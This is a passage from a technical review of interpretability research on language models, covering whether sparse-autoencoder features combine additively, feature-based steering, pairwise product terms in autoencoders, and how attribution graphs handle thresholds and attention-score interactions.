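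The effect of depth is harder to attribute to the features. The residual was lower at the late layer than at the early layer in eight of nine comparisons, and the same was true for the rotated coordinates. A late layer has less computation after it, and if that remaining computation were exactly linear, the residual would be zero whatever the features were. In the smallest Pythia model, the copying residual was 0.137 at layer 1 and 0.0007 at layer 5, the last layer, after which almost nothing remains except the conversion to logits. Llama was the exception, as its copying residual rose from 0.200 at layer 8 to 0.256 at layer 27.

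The residual also depends on the size of the intervention. Deleting about half of the strongest features at a position is a large change, and any smooth function is closer to linear over a smaller one. When the researchers subtracted only half of each contribution instead of deleting it entirely, the residual fell in eight of nine cases. A figure such as 0.05 therefore describes the model under one particular kind of intervention.

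### Conjunctions that the residual cannot register

Most of the documented conjunctions join inputs at different positions, such as the two pieces of a word, a subject and a relation, or the digits of two numbers. Ma and colleagues delete features at a single position, so they can detect a joint effect only after attention has brought both inputs there and before the network combines them.

Once a feature has combined its inputs, the residual no longer reflects that conjunction. For example, the feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku for the final digits 6 and 9 is a clear conjunction, but if it then adds a fixed amount to the logits of answers ending in 5, it contributes nothing to the residual. We would therefore expect a model that computes many conjunctions early and adds up the results to have a low residual at a late layer.

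The design also ignores weaker features, and a position can have around a hundred active ones. In Gemma 3 1B, increasing the number of features from 6 to 20 raised the residual from 0.046 to 0.087 for the greater-than task and from 0.021 to 0.032 for copying. Sixteen features is therefore not a natural cutoff, although the residual grows slowly.

Fitting each prompt separately doesn't show how a feature's effect depends on the rest of the text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same SAE feature from Gemma 2 on many prompts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. They focused on features that were active on at least 90% of the prompts in tasks where the model must copy a token or follow a rule that the prompt sets. In one task, deleting nine of these features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while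 deleting nine other features of similar activity left it at 94%. Yet removing any one such feature mostly changed the logits in different directions on different prompts. Features for facts about cities had more consistent effects, but even these usually spread over several directions.

A feature that supports copying has to promote whichever token the prompt presents for copying, so the effect depends on both the feature and the token. Within a single prompt the token doesn't change, so this joint effect looks like a fixed contribution from the feature. The low residuals for copying therefore show that the features at one position mostly don't alter one another's effects when the text is held constant, but not that copying is additive.

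### Adding features to steer a model

SAE features interact much more when researchers use them to steer a model, which means adding a feature's direction to the stream to change what the model does. Ma and colleagues took 16 features and their strengths from *CorrSteer* (2025), a steering method that picks features whose activity correlates with success on a task. They tried 1,024 combinations on Llama 3.1, using 1,400 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. They used half of the combinations for fitting and half for testing.

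| | Single effects | With pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Additivity residual | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Rank correlation | 0.59 | 0.78 |

The sum of the separate feature effects explains only about a third of the variation in accuracy, which leaves a larger residual than a single AND of three features would. Part of the residual must come from scoring by accuracy, which can make effects that add in the logits look like joint effects. The 16 features are also in 16 different layers, from 12 to 30, so the model processes the change from an early feature before it reaches the layer of a later one. In the main experiment, all the features were in the same place.

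The result is also unstable. Across the benchmark's 14 subjects, the residual for single effects ranged from 0.22 in engineering to 0.92 in chemistry, and adding pairs made the predictions worse in five subjects, including law and mathematics. The true residual can't rise when a model gains terms, so the worse predictions come from fitting error. Estimating 137 coefficients from 512 combinations adds roughly a third to the error, so the pairs have to explain about a quarter of what the single effects miss before the fit improves. A smaller run of 384 combinations gave a residual of 0.78 for 16 features, rather than 0.64. In that run, the residual rose from 0.26 with six features to 0.79 with twenty.

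*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) also gives some support for interactions in steering. It reports that in some layers, steering a single feature corrected more answers than steering all the selected features together, and attributes this to neglected interactions between features. If every feature helped and their effects added, steering all of them would do at least as well as steering the best one. But a count of corrected answers has the same problem of scale as accuracy, and steering all the features at once may simply be too strong.

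Adding up feature effects therefore works worst under steering, and steering results are a poor guide to how often a model combines features without intervention. They still matter to anyone who plans to control a model by adding several directions at once.

### Letting pairs of features write to the stream

An ordinary SAE can represent a conjunction only as a separate feature. It reconstructs the activation as a sum, so if its "star" and "coffee" features are both active, it adds their two directions whether the text is about Starbucks or about an actor drinking coffee. To distinguish the two cases, it needs a Starbucks feature, which doesn't show that it combines "star" and "coffee".

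Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, changed the way the SAE rebuilds the activation. Their features are still weighted sums of the activation followed by a threshold, but the reconstruction also contains products of the activations of pairs and triples of features. A pair's product is zero unless both features are active, so each pair can write something to the stream that neither feature writes alone. (*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) describes an alternative in which each feature is itself built from products of activation values.)

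An SAE with 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs of features, far too many for each to have its own direction. Koromilas and colleagues therefore gave each feature a short list of numbers (64 for the smallest GPT-2) and computed each pair's effect from its two features' lists. This adds only about 3% to the number of parameters, but it means the pairs' effects aren't independent, so a strong effect for one pair may be a by-product of fitting another.

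They trained ordinary SAEs and the new kind on four language models, with three ways of enforcing sparsity, and tested how well a single feature could sort texts by language, topic, sentiment or similar properties. On a scale from 0 to 100, the new SAEs scored higher in all 12 settings. The gain averaged about 8 points and ranged from less than 1 in a Gemma 2 setting to 12 in a GPT-2 setting. It shrinks when the classifier may use more features. For one GPT-2 SAE, it was 10.8 points with one feature and 2.4 with five. Each new feature seems to combine information that an ordinary SAE spreads over several.

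The reconstruction results are evidence against a stronger conclusion. The new SAE is the same as the ordinary one when all its product terms are zero, so its error should be lower if the activations held much that only products could describe. Its error was lower in three of the 12 settings, the same in two and slightly higher in seven. The language model also worked about equally well when run on activations rebuilt by either SAE. Products of features and dedicated features for combinations thus look like two descriptions of the same activations, and in either case the model has to compute "Starbucks" from its parts.

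In the Starbucks example, a feature for "star" and a feature for "coffee" and "tea" were both active on "Starbucks" in a sentence about beer with espresso. The ordinary SAE instead had a feature for companies such as Apple and Google. Other pairs combine "surgery" with transgender topics for "gender reassignment surgery", and "genetic" with "mod" for "genetically-modified". Koromilas and colleagues selected these examples, so they may not be typical.

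They also checked whether the strong pairs are just the frequent ones. Over a million web texts, the strength of a pair's learned effect had a correlation of 0.06 with how often its two features were active together. For the ordinary SAE, the covariance of the two activations had a correlation of 0.82 with the same count, but this is a weak benchmark because covariance and co-occurrence are nearly the same quantity. The 0.06 figure does separate interaction from correlation, as Butler and colleagues urged, but weights unrelated to language would also score close to zero.

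A further test is therefore needed to tell whether the pairs mean anything. Among the 10,000 most active features in GPT-2, about 292,000 of the 50 million pairs had a noticeable effect. GPT-4o-mini judged 70,000 of these by how well example sentences matched the concept that the two features suggest together, and about 12% scored above 0.9 out of 1. The sentences came from places where both features were active, so some would match because of how they were chosen. Scores for random pairs that are active together would make the 12% easier to interpret.

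Finally, the steering experiment is additive. For 27 combined concepts, Koromilas and colleagues took the directions of the two single features from the SAE trained with product terms and added them to GPT-2's residual stream, leaving out the pair's own term. With the directions for "Canada" and "oil", the model continued a sentence about a controversial cross-border pipeline with "Keystone XL". With the ordinary SAE's directions, it continued with "Trans Mountain". Steering raised the target word's rank on 230 of 324 prompts, and the directions from the SAE trained with product terms beat the ordinary ones for 21 of the 27 concepts. Training with product terms evidently produced single features that steer better in pairs. Later layers may well combine the two directions jointly, but testing whether the pair's term represents the conjunction would require adding that term, both alone and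 together with the two directions.

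## What attribution graphs keep and lose when inputs act jointly

The additivity residual averages over many combinations of features, while an attribution graph covers only the features active on one prompt. The graph splits each feature's input into contributions that add up exactly, so it is right about what each feature received on that prompt. Whether it also predicts what a feature would do without one of its inputs depends on the parts of the model that the method holds fixed.

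### What is linear in the graph

Ameisen and colleagues build each graph from a modified copy of the model. They replace the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder and copy the attention patterns and normalisation denominators from the original model's run on the prompt. They also add the transcoder's reconstruction error as a constant, so the copy's activations and logits match the original's exactly on that prompt.

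The only nonlinear step left is the threshold of each transcoder feature. Between features, the copy only multiplies by constants and adds, so the edges into a feature sum exactly to its total input. Each edge's weight covers all the routes to the target, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. A function called JumpReLU then leaves the total input unchanged if it exceeds the feature's threshold and returns zero otherwise.

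Some edges come from error nodes, which represent what the transcoder fails to reconstruct. These nodes have no incoming edges, so a conjunction within one would look like a single input of unknown origin. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, which isn't small.

### The same edges for an adder and an AND

The table compares two hypothetical features that each receive two inputs of 1, one with a threshold of 0 and the other with a threshold of 1.5.

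| | Threshold 0 | Threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming edges | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Activation with both inputs | 2 | 2 |
| Activation with one input removed | 1 | 0 |
| Activation with one input set to −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction term | 0 | 2 |

Removing one input halves the adder's activation and reduces the AND's to zero. With both inputs present, the ReLU neurons in the first section had different outputs, 0.5 for the AND and 2 for the adder, but the JumpReLU features both have an activation of 2. Their outgoing edges can therefore match too, in which case the two graphs don't distinguish the features.

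An edge's size also doesn't reliably show whether the feature needs that input. If the threshold is 1.5 and the inputs are 1.4 and 0.2, their sum of 1.6 activates the feature, and removing either one turns it off. The feature needs both inputs, although one edge is seven times as large as the other. Ameisen and colleagues prune their graphs by influence, so edge size affects which edges a reader sees. Each edge counts as its share of the absolute input to its target, so the smaller edge counts for one eighth, and the calculation doesn't include the threshold.

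The threshold is a known parameter of the transcoder, so a graph could show it beside each feature's total input. Readers could then work out which inputs a feature can lose and still be active. But the graphs would still omit inactive features by default. A feature that needs two inputs and receives only one doesn't appear. A feature that another one suppresses doesn't appear either, although it might become active if the suppressing feature were removed. Ameisen and colleagues found such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for known entities suppress "can't answer" features. They suggest searching for inactive features that are one removal away from being active, and comparing pairs of prompts.

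### Joint dependence in attention scores

Attention can also hide a joint effect, because it multiplies its inputs. A head scores an earlier position by taking the dot product of a query vector from the current position and a key vector from the earlier one, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights. A feature in the query and a feature in the key can therefore act together as an AND.

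An attribution graph includes attention only as a fixed weight inside an edge, so the features that make a head attend to a position get no edge for that effect. This hides more than a threshold does, because an AND at a threshold still has an edge for each input.

For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has edges from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show that the model used that word because it follows an earlier "Aunt" and the current token is also "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model chose 1945. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases where this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless".

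The missing step is easier to see in a small model. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 working parts, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. They trained the split so that the model needs only a few parts on any given text. An attention score is then a sum of terms, one for each pair of a query part and a key part.

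One query part in the second layer is active on most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", but it usually affects the output only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. After "he" or "they", it is still active but the model doesn't need it. This is because the query part raises an attention score only where it meets a matching key part. It has two main matching key parts, one that responds to "it" and another that responds most strongly to "there". The query part and the second key part together detect phrases such as "there is". This fits an AND, because the verb alone has little effect. However, the pair for "it" often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, so it responds to two words in order and not to a grammatical construction.

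Some products in attention are not conjunctions in practice, because one factor is nearly always present and the product depends on the other alone. Bushnaq and colleagues also found a query part that matters on 96.7% of tokens and a key part that matters on 99.8%, which together make heads attend to recent tokens. The same query part combines with a key part for punctuation and similar tokens, which matters on 16% of tokens, so that product depends on whether such a token is present. The vast majority of the attention scores in that layer seem to involve at least one of the two nearly constant parts. Pairs like "there" with "is" therefore look like the minority there, though one layer of a very small model is weak evidence about large ones.

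Large models do have clear cases of inputs acting jointly. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) studied an attention head in Claude 3.5 Haiku using 185 sentences that list five cities and claim they are all in one country, when one isn't. In 98% of the sentences, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. Adding a score for the country to a score for the city can't produce this, because Madrid has to score higher than Paris when the country is France and lower when it is Spain. A sum failed on Jack's and Alice's swapped cities for the same reason.

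The same head shows how far off a frozen attention weight can be. In a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended with a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an unremarkable "a", where an earlier head had written Zambia features. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08, but a graph drawn for the original text would hold it at 0.87.

### Extending the graphs to attention

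Four months after the original method, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added an explanation of attention scores, which the original method lacked. They used SAEs to write the residual stream at the query and key positions as sums of features. Multiplying out the two sums gives the attention score as one term for each pair of a query feature and a key feature, plus terms for constants and reconstruction errors. They also calculated how much each head contributes to each edge, so a reader can trace an edge to the heads behind it and then to the feature pairs that explain those heads' scores.

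For the Aunt Sally prompt, the relevant heads attend to names, especially names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested this by scaling the "name of aunt or uncle" features on the first "Sally", changing them only where the chosen heads compute their keys. When they removed these features or made them negative, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt.

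Each query-key feature pair has a joint effect on the attention score, but the effects of different pairs can add. In a version of the prompt with "Aunt Mary Sue", the query feature for "Mary" pairs with a key feature for the token after "Mary", and features for names of aunts and uncles pair with each other. The crossed pairs contribute little, so the score is roughly a sum of ANDs. Some terms aren't joint. In the multiple-choice example, a constant on the query side pairs with a "correct answer" feature on the key side, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. A query feature that is active when the text calls for a multiple-choice answer strengthens this tendency.

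This picture has some independent support. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, which also breaks attention scores into interpretable parts, reports that high scores arise when query and key features align in a small shared subspace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) studied how a model with sparse attention gives "small" as the opposite of "large". Five pairs of query and key vectors carried 80% of the attribution from the "large" features to the answer. Features at the last token mainly determined the queries, and features for "opposite" and "large" determined the keys.

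In the extension, a hundred active features at each of two positions make 10,000 pairs for every head. The terms for these pairs explain the score for one position, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions, because the softmax normalizes across them. Kamath and colleagues don't yet have an automatic way to find the pairs that lower another position's score. The new graphs recover joint effects in attention, but they use SAEs on the residual stream instead of transcoders, so their edges through MLP layers are no longer linear and they lose the exact sums that the original graphs had for MLPs.

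A correct list of pairs for one prompt may not generalise to other prompts. The tokenizer for Claude 3.5 Haiku splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and one head attends from the second piece to the first. The pair terms link a feature for "1" to a feature for the three digits, which suggests a rule for every year from 1000 to 1999. Luger and colleagues tried the other years in a fixed sentence and found that the head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the pair terms had shown this cut-off.

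### Dividing the credit for a product

A method that gives each input a single number has to choose how to divide a product between its factors. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) shows that the derivative of an attention score with respect to the query is proportional to the key, and vice versa. Suppose the query contributes 2 and the key 3, so that the score is their product, 6. Gradient times input then gives 6 to each, or 12 in total. The usual correction, the half rule, halves the gradient, so each input gets 3 and the shares sum to 6. However, removing either input still reduces the score to 0.

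The softmax also adds error. Suppose one position has a score of 5 and the only other position has a score of 0. The first position gets an attention weight of 0.993, where the slope is so flat that gradient times input attributes only 0.03 to the score. Setting the score to 0 would lower the weight by 0.49, about fifteen times as much. Bushnaq and colleagues describe this as a known fault of gradient attributions, including those in their own graphs.

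First-order shares can nevertheless find the right components. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They froze the attention patterns, the normalisation and the soft threshold inside each neuron, and used the half rule for the remaining products. They then tested the highest-scoring neurons for subject-verb agreement in the original model, with nothing frozen. The model kept almost all of its preference for the right verb form when they set all but about 200 neurons to their average activations, and lost almost all of it when they set only those 200 to their averages. The experiment doesn't test whether those neurons act jointly, and Ma and colleagues found low additivity residuals for subject-verb agreement anyway.

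### Testing the graphs by perturbation

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing a feature's activation in the original model, holding the MLP outputs in a chosen range of layers at the values implied by that change, and letting the rest of the model run. They kept the attention patterns at their original values throughout, so these experiments can't measure joint effects in attention scores.

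One test removed each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured how much the features after it changed. The ranking of these changes had a correlation of 0.72 with the ranking the graphs predicted. In a similar test on the model's output, influence along all paths in the graph predicted the effect of removing a feature better than direct edges did, and direct edges predicted it better than the feature's activation.

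Ameisen and colleagues also made the same change in the original model and in the copy used to build the graph. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The mismatch grew considerably over later layers. They conclude that their descriptions may be accurate only at a very coarse level, and that their predictions are much worse many layers after the change.

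With attention frozen, a direct edge is almost certain to pass these tests, because the edge and the experiment both measure the same linear effect. If the researcher holds the layers fixed right up to the target feature, the agreement is guaranteed. A more meaningful test is whether the effects carry on to the next feature and then to the answer.

These experiments could also miss conjunctions between groups of features. In one case study, an 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital" and features for "Analytics" both feed a group that promotes outputs beginning with "DA", and suppressing either weakens that group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature has a threshold of 1.5 and receives 0.1 from each of ten "Digital" features and ten "Analytics" features. Removing one of the twenty lowers the total input from 2 to 1.9,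 a loss of 5%, as its edge predicts. Removing all ten features of one group lowers the total to 1, which is below the threshold, so the feature turns off.

The tests over 20 prompts removed one feature at a time, so they would have recorded the 5% loss. The experiments on this acronym and on addition changed whole groups, but they set each feature to the negative of its activation. In the example, this takes the total to 0 and turns the target off even if its threshold is 0, the same problem as in the Dallas graph. To tell an adder from an AND, a researcher would have to set each group to zero, alone and together. That may be hard to do cleanly, because Ameisen and colleagues found that they often had to go below zero to change the model's answer at all. They suspect that their features capture only part of the mechanism.

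The single-feature tests are evidence against one kind of conjunction, in which a feature stops activating when any one of many small inputs is missing. Such features would produce many pairs with a small predicted influence and a large measured effect, but there are few such pairs in the scatter plots that Ameisen and colleagues show for three prompts.

### Local summary or misleading weight

Ameisen and colleagues claim only that their graphs are locally valid. They compare the modified copy of the model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and departs from it further away, and they treat edges as hypotheses to test with interventions. On this view, an edge of 1 into a feature with a total input of 2 correctly shows that the source supplied half of the total, but an intervention is needed to find out what happens without the source.

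Bushnaq and colleagues criticize attribution graphs, including their own, for recording how strongly one node influenced another but not the function that connects them. As a result, nobody can compute the model's output from the graph alone. The forum post *attributing to interactions with gcpd and gwpd* argues that an effect may not flow through any single input, and that a researcher who never considers interactions may not notice what is missing.

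The objection is easier to answer for thresholds than for attention. If thresholds are added, a transcoder graph gives a feature's activation as a function of its direct inputs, as long as the attention patterns and normalisation stay fixed. But many questions about what would happen without an input involve changes in attention. Without "Aunt" at the end of the prompt, nothing would lead the model to attend to "Sally", and an edge with a frozen attention weight can't reflect that.

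Bushnaq and colleagues also have evidence that a small graph can mislead readers about which parts of a model matter. Their model predicts "her" after "The princess lost" with a probability of 0.586. Keeping only 150 parts of the model raises this to 1.000. When they instead removed the other parts partially, in the most damaging combination, the probability fell to 0.443. Parts left out of the graph can therefore still affect the prediction, depending on which of them remain.

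Another of their experiments supports the additive summary. The model closes an angle bracket after "u, v" with a probability of 0.547, and two MLP parts in different layers contribute most to this. Removing one lowers the probability to 0.158, removing the other lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. In log odds, the separate losses are 1.86 and 1.32, and the joint loss is 3.22, almost exactly their sum, even though one part feeds into the other's layer. The same removals look like a partial AND when measured in probability, with an interaction term of 0.547 − 0.158 − 0.243 + 0.046 = 0.19.

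This is one prompt, and the parts may have been easy to separate. Bushnaq and colleagues also roughly estimated how often parts could interact inside the MLPs by measuring how strongly each pair feeds the same neurons at the same time. In the first layer, most pairs overlapped very little, and many of the large overlaps were between parts that belong together or involved a few parts that overlap with almost everything. The second layer had many more large overlaps. Overlap makes a joint effect possible but doesn't guarantee one, and the estimate doesn't measure how much any interaction changes the output.
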